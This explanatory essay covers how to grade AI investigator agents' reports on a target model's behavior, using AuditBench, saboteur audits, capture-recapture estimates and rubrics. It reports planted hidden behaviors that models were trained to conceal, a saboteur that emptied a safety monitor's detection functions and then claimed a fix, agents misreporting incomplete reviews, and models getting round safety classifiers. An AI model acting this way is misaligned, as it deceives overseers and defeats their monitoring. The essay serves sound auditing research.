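# Grading AI-written reports on a model's behavior when there is no answer key

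## Reports on an unknown model and why they have no answer key

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, picks up its behavior in training. Its developers choose the training data and the rewards, but they learn how the finished model behaves much as its users do, by trying it out. People did this by hand for years, but since 2025 AI companies have given a growing share of the work to other AI systems. An investigator is an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and takes many steps without a person directing each one) that tests another model, the target model, and reports what it found. If its instructions leave open what to look for, it writes a characterization report, which describes the target model's behavior in separate claims and gives the evidence for them.

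Somebody then has to grade that report. Grading is easy with an answer key, which is a statement of the correct finding fixed before the work began. A report on an unknown model has no key, because anyone who could write one wouldn't need the investigator. The remaining options are to grade the report against a list of criteria, have a language model or a human expert judge it, or test its claims on new data. Each of these produces a score, but it's often unclear what the score measures.

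### From first probe to final report

An investigator starts with access to the target model and an instruction, which may be as vague as "look for concerning behavior." In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built an investigator agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and run interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity instead of its text. In Anthropic's example, the internal activity suggested that the target recommends bottled water too often, and the agent then checked and found that it did.

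An investigator without inside access follows much the same steps, starting by sending a wide spread of prompts and reading the replies. When something looks odd, such as a two-line reply to a nervous novice where other users got a page, the investigator writes down a hypothesis and sends pairs of prompts that differ only in the suspected cause. Each pair is repeated many times because a language model picks its words partly at random, so a single difference could be chance. If the difference persists, the investigator checks how widely it applies, for example whether it appears in cooking questions or only in programming ones, then saves the transcripts and turns to the next oddity. Anthropic's agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, a familiar problem in science, and the company got better results by running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings.

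In the larger audits, the investigator also creates the situation in which the target is tested. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarizes Anthropic's main broad test of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend). In that test, the investigator can set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It can also play the user, invent the results that the target's tools return, write the opening of the target's replies, and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Anthropic runs 2,300 such sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions, and a separate model scores the target on roughly 30 dimensions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that an auditor that has to invent a plausible environment from scratch can produce contrived situations,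 inconsistencies, and cues that reveal the test.

The investigator then writes up the findings. A full claim in a characterization report includes the behavior, the conditions under which it appears, what the investigator compared it with, how often or how strongly it occurs, the transcripts or counts behind it, and how sure the investigator is. Developers' published reports don't give all of these parts for every finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives a comparison for one finding, that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. For rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, the card instead gives a frequency, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It also has a section on possible blind spots of the automated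 audit. A characterization report needs one too, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the investigator tested for a behavior and didn't see it or never thought to test for it.

A report also describes the investigator's own work, and that description can be false even if every claim about the target is true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured this on review tasks. Agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A grader who sees only the final text is unlikely to notice. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate cyberattacks, addresses this by scoring the investigation and the write-up separately. If an agent surfaces an attack event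 but doesn't report it, the event counts only toward the investigation score.

This was mostly a laboratory concern until developers began to use investigators on the models they sell. When Anthropic examined OpenAI's models in 2025, its agent produced thousands of simulated interactions, which staff assessed through model-written summaries and their own reading. At Google DeepMind, *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) audited Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive for sabotage, and added an investigator that runs targeted experiments to find out what drives the misbehavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that alter a task, observe the target's response and adapt the next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to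 make such auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases, the arguments a developer gives for believing a model is safe, so a bad report could then contribute to the release of an unsafe model.

### One planted behavior or a whole unknown model

Researchers who build investigators usually test them on a simpler problem. They train a behavior into a model and see whether the investigator can identify it. The investigator isn't told what the behavior is, but may be told that there is one. Grading is then nearly a yes-or-no decision. In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with such planted behaviors, a language model compares the investigator's guesses with the description of the real behavior and returns a 1 or a 0.

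An investigator that finds nothing has failed if a behavior was planted, but with an unknown model, an empty report could be correct, or the investigator could have looked in the wrong places. The report reads the same either way. Anthropic asked about its own work, "Did our audit catch everything?" There is also no fixed number of right answers. If one investigator writes that the target flatters its users and another splits this into flattery about essays, business plans and poems, a grader who counts findings will give the second three times the credit for the same discovery. A true finding may also be one that nobody has seen before, so the grader can't simply recognize it.

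Researchers can check a report's claims about minor habits by waiting to see what the model does, but they can rarely do this for the behaviors that worry safety researchers most. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, observe that nobody can safely put an advanced model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately flawed models, and then have to judge how much they can learn from them.

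Bowkis and her or his co-workers' vocabulary for this kind of judgment is useful for the whole subject.

 

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which they take from Leike. A crisp task, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task, such as concluding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment of them is systematically flawed. An investigation mixes crisp and fuzzy tasks. Counting the words in a reply is crisp, but even automated searches for misbehavior, which look crisp from outside, involve decisions about which behaviors to look for, how to build the environment, how to read a transcript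 and how to present the results.

### What a score could measure

"Good report" can mean at least five things, and they pull against each other.

Truth is the share of a report's claims that are true, and coverage is the share of the target model's real, relevant behaviors that the report identifies. Suppose a target has twenty behaviors worth knowing about. One investigator correctly reports two of them and nothing else. Another makes thirty claims, of which fifteen are right and fifteen wrong. The short report scores 100% on truth and 10% on coverage, and the long one scores 50% and 75%. A team that plans to retest every claim would want the long report, while a regulator about to quote from a report would want the short one. *LEGION* can compute both figures because each of its scenarios comes with a list of what there is to find. On an unknown model, a grader can still estimate truth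 by checking claims one at a time, but can't calculate coverage because nobody knows how many relevant behaviors the model has.

Specificity is how much detail a claim gives. "The model sometimes gets facts wrong" is true of every language model, so users learn little from it. "The model invents page numbers in about a third of its citations to legal textbooks" would help a law firm, but it could be wrong about the page numbers, the fraction or the textbooks. Each added detail is another chance to be mistaken, so a score that rewards only truth pushes investigators toward vague claims. To prevent this, the grading prompt in *AuditBench* has a rule that vague or general observations don't count.

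A grader also has to consider how important the findings are. OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent disabled security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications. A report with that single finding is more useful to a security team than one with ten accurate remarks about bullet points and emoji, but it would score lower on a count of true claims. Importance also depends on the reader, since a teacher choosing a tutoring program might care a good deal about the formatting.

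An investigator is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely turn out to be true, and likewise for other confidence levels. Calibration is useful but easy to overrate. An investigator that assigns 50% to every claim and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reader can't tell which claims to believe. An investigator that ranks its claims well but is always somewhat overconfident would score worse on calibration but be more useful, because a reader who knows its record can correct for the overconfidence.

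### Five claims about one model

A hypothetical report makes these problems easier to handle. An investigator has spent a day on an unknown target model and returns five claims:

1. The model gives shorter answers to users who say they are beginners.
2. It overpraises users' own writing.
3. It avoids criticizing its developer.
4. It takes different political positions in French.
5. It is "generally well aligned".

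Claim 1 is testable as written. A grader can ask a few hundred questions, each with and without a sentence saying the user is a beginner, and compare the lengths of the answers. The claim leaves out how much shorter the answers are and on which topics, so a tiny average difference would confirm it. Still, two graders would run roughly the same test.

The word "overpraises" in claim 2 implies a standard for how much praise the writing deserves. A grader can avoid setting that standard by showing the model the same essay twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the verdicts. This is a sensible test of a slightly different claim, that the model favors the user's writing. A model that overpraises everyone's essays would show no difference between the two conditions, but claim 2 would still be true of it.

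Claim 3 lacks a comparison. If the model rarely criticizes its developer, it may be reluctant to criticize that company in particular, or it may be cautious about all companies. Before the claim can be tested, the grader needs matched questions about other firms with similarly well-documented failings, and has to decide whether a softened criticism counts as an avoided one.

The grader can test Claim 4 almost immediately, but it is weaker than it looks. The comparison is presumably with English. The translations have to match, and the grader has to know how much the model's answers vary when it gets the same English question twice, or they will mistake ordinary randomness for an effect of language. A more awkward problem is that "different" doesn't specify a direction. Over two hundred political questions, some answers will differ by chance, and any of them would seem to support the claim.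 A claim that the model is "more favorable to state pensions in French than in English" would be easier to prove wrong.

No test can settle claim 5 as it stands, because it names no behavior, condition or comparison. It has the same fault as "The model is biased", which *AuditBench* gives investigators as an example of a bad answer. A broad claim can still be testable. Anthropic reports that on its automated behavioral audit Mythos 5.1 is a slight regression from Opus 5 in overall misaligned behavior. That is about as broad as claim 5, but it names a measure and a comparison, so someone with access to the audit could rerun it and get a different result. The statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties" is closer to claim 5, because its truth depends on what counts as concerning and how hard the company looked.

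### Reliability, validity and gaming

Whether a score can be trusted depends on the same three properties, whatever assigns it. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same report agree. Validity is how well the score measures what it is meant to measure, here the truth and usefulness of the report. Robustness to gaming is how well the score remains valid when an investigator benefits from a high one. Gaming means raising the score, intentionally or not, without making the report truer or more useful.

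Raw agreement is a poor measure of reliability, because graders who accept most claims will agree often by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders judge the same 100 claims and each accepts 70. They both accept 60, both reject 20, and split on the other 20, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each had accepted 70% of the claims at random, they would both have accepted a claim with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both rejected it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Their agreement is a little over halfway from chance to perfect, which is weaker than the 80% figure suggests.

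The same arithmetic applies to higher agreement rates. *LEGION* uses a model judge to decide whether a report contains each expected finding, and its team agreed with the judge on 98% of the 100 judgments they checked by hand. That 98% would give a kappa of 0.96 if about half of the findings were present, because chance agreement would be 0.50. If the judge and the humans had each marked 98 of the 100 as present, chance agreement would be about 0.96 and kappa only about 0.49.

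Grades can be highly reliable without being valid. Two graders who both mistake confident prose for evidence will agree far more often than chance would predict, but their grades will be wrong.

Validity can also fail because the investigator's tests don't represent the world outside them. *Gram* found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated trajectories, but also that more realistic environments, without nudges to misbehave, tended to bring sabotage close to zero. The 2–3% correctly describes those scenarios, and a grader who reran them would confirm it, but a reader who took it as a forecast for ordinary use would probably be misled. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results tell us much outside the specific settings of the test.

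Models that notice they are being tested make this worse. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the two newest Claude configurations voiced suspicion that they were under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their real-world behavior harder to predict. The direction of the error isn't obvious either. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test is meant to check, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production. If that pattern is general, claims that rank one model against another should hold up better in real use than claims that state a rate.

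Claim 5 shows how easily an investigator can game the grading. No test can refute "generally well aligned", so a grader that deducts points only for refuted claims will never penalize it, and an investigator can pad its report with similar claims.

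## Scoring against planted behaviors and estimating what a report misses

When researchers plant behaviors in a model, the grader knows what there is to find, so they can score a report clearly and give no credit for a claim like "generally well aligned". It is harder to say what that score means for a report on a model without planted behaviors.

### How AuditBench arrives at a success rate

*AuditBench* plants 14 behaviors in copies of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else, and another leans slightly toward Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team installed each behavior by training on either conversations that display it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it.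 It then trained the models not to admit to the behavior, using either examples of good evasions or a tougher method that also penalizes confessions. Combining the two installation methods with the two concealment methods gives four versions of each behavior, for a total of 56 models.

The secrecy training was necessary because, before it, the document-trained models in *AuditBench* admitted to their planted behaviors on about 51% of test prompts. After the tougher method, they did so on about 2%.

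The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 settings it also gets an extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it must narrow its findings to at most 10 predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the predictions, and the investigation succeeds if any one of them captures the planted behavior. The team ran 16 investigations of each target in each tool setting, so each success rate below covers 896 investigations.

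| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, user-message sampling or prefilled replies | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat with a target steered toward "honesty" | 22.3% |
| Chat and prefilled replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and user-message sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
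| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Raw text completion means giving the target a fragment such as "INTERNAL MEMO:" without any chat formatting and letting it continue. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts of this kind, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the same technique was no better than chat, partly because the investigator never tried it in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion. Honesty steering made the investigations worse, because the steered targets often admitted to misalignment they didn't have and the investigator pursued it.

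The investigator's success depended nearly as much on how the researchers built the target model as on which tool it used. Averaged over tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training and 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with the tougher kind. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors.

The numbers from 2025 came from different games, so they don't form a trend with these. Anthropic gave its investigator agent a model with a hidden goal, which three of four human teams had found earlier. A human team can play such a game only once because it then knows the answer, but an agent can start fresh each time. A single agent won 13% of the time, and many agents with pooled findings won 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the gain may come from more attempts rather than better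 reasoning. Anthropic also warned that it had developed the agent on the same game it used for the test. A separate red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the transcripts.

### Ten guesses and one right answer

AuditBench's rule doesn't penalize false predictions, so an investigator can get a respectable score with little accuracy. Suppose it makes ten independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right. All ten are wrong with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the investigator succeeds about 65% of the time, even though nine of its ten guesses are typically wrong. A success rate of 35.5% requires only a 4.3% chance per guess, and 58.0% requires 8.3%. These figures don't estimate how accurate the predictions were, because real guesses aren't independent. An investigator that has misread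 its target will make several related mistakes.

The instructions also encourage the investigator to make more guesses. They say that there is a planted behavior, that the investigator should finish close to the limit of ten guesses if the evidence supports that many, and that it shouldn't delete a weaker candidate merely because another looks stronger. This advice helps an investigator score well on the benchmark, but it is poor advice for writing a report that someone will act on. The benchmark can still compare tools, which is its main purpose, because every setting gets the same ten guesses, but the share of false predictions has to be measured separately.

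An investigator also gets no credit for reporting a real behavior that nobody planted. In the first version of AuditBench, some target models failed to stop at the end of their reply and went on to write the user's next message. The AuditBench team found this by having a language model scan 11,060 finished transcripts for behaviors other than the planted ones. The fault appeared in 20.3% of them, almost all from models with the tougher secrecy training. The team traced it to a bug in the training data, retrained the models and reran its experiments. An investigator that reported the fault in the original models would have scored 0 for it, even though any user would notice the defect. An investigator might also have noticed the fault and left it out of its report, because the instructions exclude formatting artifacts.

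The score also depends on how closely a prediction has to match the key. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used the AuditBench investigator on models with hidden preferences and counted a session as a success only if the final report named the concrete preference, for example "preference for owls". A report that said only "favors certain animals" would presumably fail, though a more lenient judge might accept it. The investigator was also told that it was looking for a preference, which makes the search easier. Success rates are hard to compare unless the matching rule and the hints given to the investigator are the same.

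The key can be wrong too, because it lists what the researchers tried to plant, and training doesn't always work. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) selected from the smaller AuditBench models, which build on Qwen3-14B. They set criteria in advance for how clearly a model had to show its planted behavior compared with ordinary Qwen, and ended up with seven models from a suite that covers 14 behaviors. If a model barely shows its planted behavior, an investigator that reports nothing may be right and still lose the point. The main Llama suite looks safer, because *AuditBench* tested each model in 50 scenarios and found the planted behavior stronger than in the untrained model in all 56 cases.

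### Three saboteurs and two innocent models

Every target in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't show whether an investigator would wrongly flag a benign model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this with five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign. To make the saboteurs, the team told a model to sabotage, removed that instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts, and trained on the rest. In one audit transcript, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, then said the service was fixed.

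An automated agent ran the audit with the settings of a real pre-release audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

Getting all five right is only modest evidence, because someone flipping a coin for each model would do so one time in 32, and someone guessing who knew there were exactly three saboteurs would do so one time in ten. The stronger evidence is that Bowman found several examples of overt sabotage for each saboteur and couldn't substantiate clear sabotage by either benign model, apart from one misleading report that he flagged as a concern.

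Working alone, the agent singled out only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its summary left out the sabotage by the other two models. Their average scores looked much like those of the benign models, and Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those with high scores for bizarre behavior. A grader who read only the summary could not have known whether the agent had missed the sabotage or had seen it and failed to report it.

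The result depends partly on which benign models were used for comparison. Those two models were more erratic than the Claude models Anthropic sells, and Treutlein and colleagues say the scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well behaved as the Claude models. However, nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and the team expects a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

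### Using experts' findings as the key

An answer key can also come from what experts have already worked out about an ordinary model. A grader can then check whether an investigator reaches the same conclusion. This avoids the worry that planted behaviors are artificial, but it raises other worries.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that together carry out a task. One well-known circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For six circuits with published expert analyses, the team asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to run experiments and explain what each component does. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations to the experts' descriptions, and by this measure the agent looked competitive with the experts.

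Claude could list the components of the famous circuit and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized them. The memorization was easy to miss because the agent never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still got some components wrong. For another circuit, Claude could guess something close to the published answer from the task alone.

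To test whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into them. Performance barely changed until the scrambled share passed about 70%, then fell sharply. The drop suggests that the agent did rely on the results. The steady performance before the drop is ambiguous, because the agent could have either remembered the answer or detected a real pattern despite the noise.

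Some of the experts' answers were also doubtful. One analysis had labeled a component of the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (word fragment) just before the current one. In a check on 150 text samples, the component attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that disputes this label probably has a valid objection, but it loses the point because its answer doesn't match the experts'.

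Comparing final answers also gave no credit for good investigation. A simpler system, which received a fixed batch of results and couldn't run follow-up experiments, scored about as well as the agent.

Keys made from published findings would have the same weakness. Once a developer describes a model's habits in a system card, later investigators may have been trained on it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided this in two ways. They used 84 small models derived from short programs, so that the role of each component followed from the program, and left out the famous circuit. They also tested agents on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B published after the agents' reported training cutoff. The second method works only until newer models are trained on data that includes that publication.

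### Estimating coverage by planting

All of these answer keys cover behaviors somebody already knows about. For a new model, it is harder to tell how many relevant behaviors the report missed, but there are two ways to estimate the number.

One way to estimate what a report misses is to plant known behaviors in a copy of the target model and see what share the investigator finds. Suppose researchers plant ten behaviors, and the investigator finds seven of them along with 14 confirmed unplanted ones. If it finds unplanted behaviors at the same 70% rate, there are about 14 / 0.7 = 20 of them, and the report missed about six.

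Ten planted behaviors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts the total between 15 and 40. Planting more behaviors would narrow the range but make the copy less like the original.

A bigger problem is the assumption that planted and natural behaviors are equally hard to find. On *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for one way of building the targets and 22.2% for another. With 14 natural findings, those rates would imply totals of 27 and 63. Nobody knows which kind of planted behavior is as hard to find as a natural one, so researchers can't tell which total to use.

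### Estimating coverage from overlap

The other estimate, capture-recapture, doesn't require planted behaviors. Ecologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With investigators, the two catches are two separate reports on the same target.

Say investigator A confirms 12 behaviors and investigator B confirms 10, and 8 of these are the same. B found 8 of A's 12, or two thirds. If B finds two thirds of everything, then its 10 findings are two thirds of 15. In general:

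estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Together, the investigators found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different behaviors, one fewer than the estimated total of 15. A combined report would have a coverage of 14/15, or 93%.

This works only if B is no more likely to find a behavior that A found than one that A missed. Two copies of the same model break that condition. They have the same weights (the numbers set during training), so they tend to try the same prompts and miss the same behaviors. Suppose the target has 30 behaviors and neither copy would ever test for 15 of them. Of the other 15, A finds 80% and B finds two thirds, independently. A then finds 12, B finds 10, and the expected overlap is 15 × 0.8 × 2/3 = 8. These are the same numbers as before, so the formula again gives 15, but A and B together have found only 14 of the 30 behaviors, or 47%.

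Blind spots don't have to be total for this to happen. Let pᵢ be the chance that a copy finds behavior i, the same for both copies. In expectation each copy finds Σpᵢ behaviors and they share Σpᵢ², so the estimate comes out near

(Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ²

This estimate equals the true number of behaviors if they are all equally easy to find, and is too low if some are easier than others. Even different investigators can find the same behaviors easy, but copies of one model are about the worst case for this overlap.

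Changing the investigator's tools may help even if the weights stay the same. With chat alone, the *AuditBench* investigator identified the animal-welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in 17. With the Petri transcripts, the counts were 37 and 41. Comparing one run from each setting should therefore give a more reliable overlap than comparing two runs from the same setting. But if the runs differ too much, with A looking only at politics and B only at coding, they will share almost nothing and the estimate will be far too high.

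The estimate also depends on what counts as the same behavior. If a stricter grader decides that two of the eight shared findings are different behaviors, the overlap drops to six and the estimated total rises from 15 to 20.

For more than two runs, a common method due to the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many behaviors remain unseen from the number that turned up only once or twice. If f₁ behaviors appeared in exactly one run and f₂ in exactly two, the standard form of the estimate is that at least about f₁² / (2f₂) remain unseen. With six behaviors that appeared once and three that appeared twice, the estimate is 36 / 6 = 6. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies an estimate of this family to samples from language models, and notes that it errs low and covers only what the chosen sampling process could still draw. In an audit, therefore, a hundred more runs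 of one investigator could make the estimate look very stable without revealing anything about behaviors that investigator would never find.

A grader should do this calculation from the lists of findings instead of accepting the investigator's figure. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an AI agent had to use capture-recapture to estimate a document count. In its first attempt, the agent named the method but only scaled up a small sample, and it didn't use the data it had already downloaded for spotting duplicates.

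### From planted behaviors to natural ones

A grader's task changes when it moves from planted behaviors to a model where nobody planted anything. AuditBench's judge is given the true description of the planted behavior and decides whether a prediction means the same thing. On an unknown model there is no such description, so the judge has to decide whether the prediction is true. A judge could be excellent at comparing descriptions and still be unable to do this, so validating it on planted behaviors is not enough reason to trust it on an unknown model.

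The scan that uncovered AuditBench's training bug gives a rough idea of the difference, because the scanning model had no answer key for unplanted behaviors. It flagged several kinds of unplanted behavior, but only one, the invented user messages, was reproducible. The team resampled the affected models about 17,000 times and saw the others in less than 1% of responses. The scan may have caught real but very rare events, but a report that presented them as the model's habits would still have been wrong.

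The share of accepted claims that are true can also drop without any change in the grader. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If half of the claims it grades are true, 90% of those it accepts are true. If only a tenth are true, half of those it accepts are true. A rate that low is plausible when an investigator looks for oddities in a fairly normal model.

The ranking of investigators can also differ between artificial and natural targets. On the semi-synthetic circuits of Khan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at describing components, with 0.59 out of 1, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.58 and GPT-5.4 at 0.46. On the natural arithmetic circuit, Claude described 8 of 10 components correctly, GPT-5.4 described 6 correctly, and Gemini got 1 right and 7 wrong. Gemini often mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it. This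 is one circuit with ten components, and it was graded by people while the others were graded by model judges, so the result doesn't establish a ranking. But it suggests that a lead on artificial targets is weak evidence of a lead on natural ones.

Planted behaviors aren't consistently easier or harder to find than natural ones, so there is no simple correction. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that both showed the same planted quirk 71% of the time. Training had damaged one so badly that it repeated itself in ordinary chat, and a tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions picked up signs of the quirk less often in that model. Across 19 such models, the tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This kind of damage makes a planted behavior harder to find than a natural one.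 Training on invented documents can make a planted behavior easier to find, by leaving traces in the model's internal activity that reveal the planted subject. The paper lists *AuditBench* among the suites that report only how often the behavior appears. That is a little harsh, since *AuditBench* also checked three of its retrained models, which kept 95.4% of the original's performance at following instructions.

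The best test of the assumption would use natural behaviors that have already been confirmed. Kane and colleagues tested a detection method this way. The method trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behavior, on the theory that a model learns faster what it already tends to do. After it worked on planted behaviors, they tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run. With 5% of the trainable parameters, this behavior reached 64% of the strength it had with full training. Two behaviors that an earlier search had failed to find in the model, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero. The same approach could test graders by checking how they score true and false claims about behaviors like these. But it took a large automated search to find the prompts that make Qwen falsely claim to have run code, so building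 a set of such cases would take a lot of work, and the set would overrepresent behaviors that existing search methods can find.

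## Rubrics that split a report into separate criteria

A grader who doesn't know the truth about a model can still check whether a report has the parts of a good one. A rubric lists those parts as criteria, which the grader scores separately and adds up. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes this as standard practice for grading generated text at scale. The studies that measured how well rubrics work graded research reports, essays and answers to professional questions, not reports on a model's behavior. The arithmetic is the same for both, but some of the best results depended on criteria that nobody could write for a model whose behavior is unknown.

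### From criteria to a total

Rubrics differ in who writes the criteria and whether each question gets its own. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) graded AI-written reports on 101 questions, ranging from consumer advice to history. One person drafted each question and its 20 to 43 criteria, a second reviewed the draft until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. These writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in each topic. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied one fixed list of 101 criteria to all 50 of its report-writing tasks, which makes scores easier to compare across tasks. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write rubrics for research plans, drawing ten criteria per plan from a published paper on the same problem.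 Human experts later rated 84% of those criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, gives the most useful rules for writing criteria. Each criterion should test one thing and contain all the information needed to score it. Most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it, and no two criteria should penalize the same mistake. The writers also gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

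A grader, usually a model judge, then gives a verdict on each criterion. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5 and count a verdict as 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Penalties reduce the numerator of this fraction but not the denominator. A report that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1, and a very bad one can score below 0.

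The five-claim report shows how this works. Suppose its investigator also quoted a transcript for each of claims 1 to 4 and listed the behaviors it didn't test for. A short rubric might give this result:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim names a specific behavior | 5 | Partly met (claim 5 doesn't) | 2.5 |
| Every claim about a specific behavior has a quoted transcript | 4 | Met | 4 |
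| At least one claim says how large or frequent the effect is | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| The report lists behaviors the investigator didn't test for | 3 | Met | 3 |
| The report is easy to follow | 1 | Met | 1 |
| The report contains a claim that no test could refute | −4 | Met (claim 5) | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 16, so the report scores 6.5 / 16, or 41%. If the grader can only answer yes or no, the first criterion gets no points and the score drops to 4 / 16, or 25%.

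This rubric breaks one of the PRBench rules, because the report loses points for "generally well aligned" on both the first line and the last. Without the last line, the yes/no score is 8 / 16, or 50%. The first line is also badly designed, since one vague claim cancels the credit for four specific ones. If the grader scores each claim separately, four of the five pass, so the report earns 4 of the 5 points and nobody has to decide what "partly" means. The total is then 12 / 16, or 75%.

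One report has scored 25%, 41%, 50% and 75% under rubrics that all look reasonable. Rubric scores are useful for comparing reports graded with the same rubric, but you can learn little from "75%" alone about how good a report is.

### Yes/no verdicts and partial credit

Sharma and colleagues tested whether partial credit is worth having by comparing three model judges with nine human annotators on 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which starts from two rates for each verdict. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the humans also gave, and recall is the share of the humans' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. F1 combines them:

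F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Suppose humans mark 70 of 100 criteria as met, and a judge marks all 100 as met. They agree on 70% of the criteria, but F1 is 0.82 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.41.

The judges reached a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no verdicts, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when "partly met" was a third option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing good systems from bad ones any better. The research systems they graded ranked in the same order either way, which supports this conclusion, but there were only three of them.

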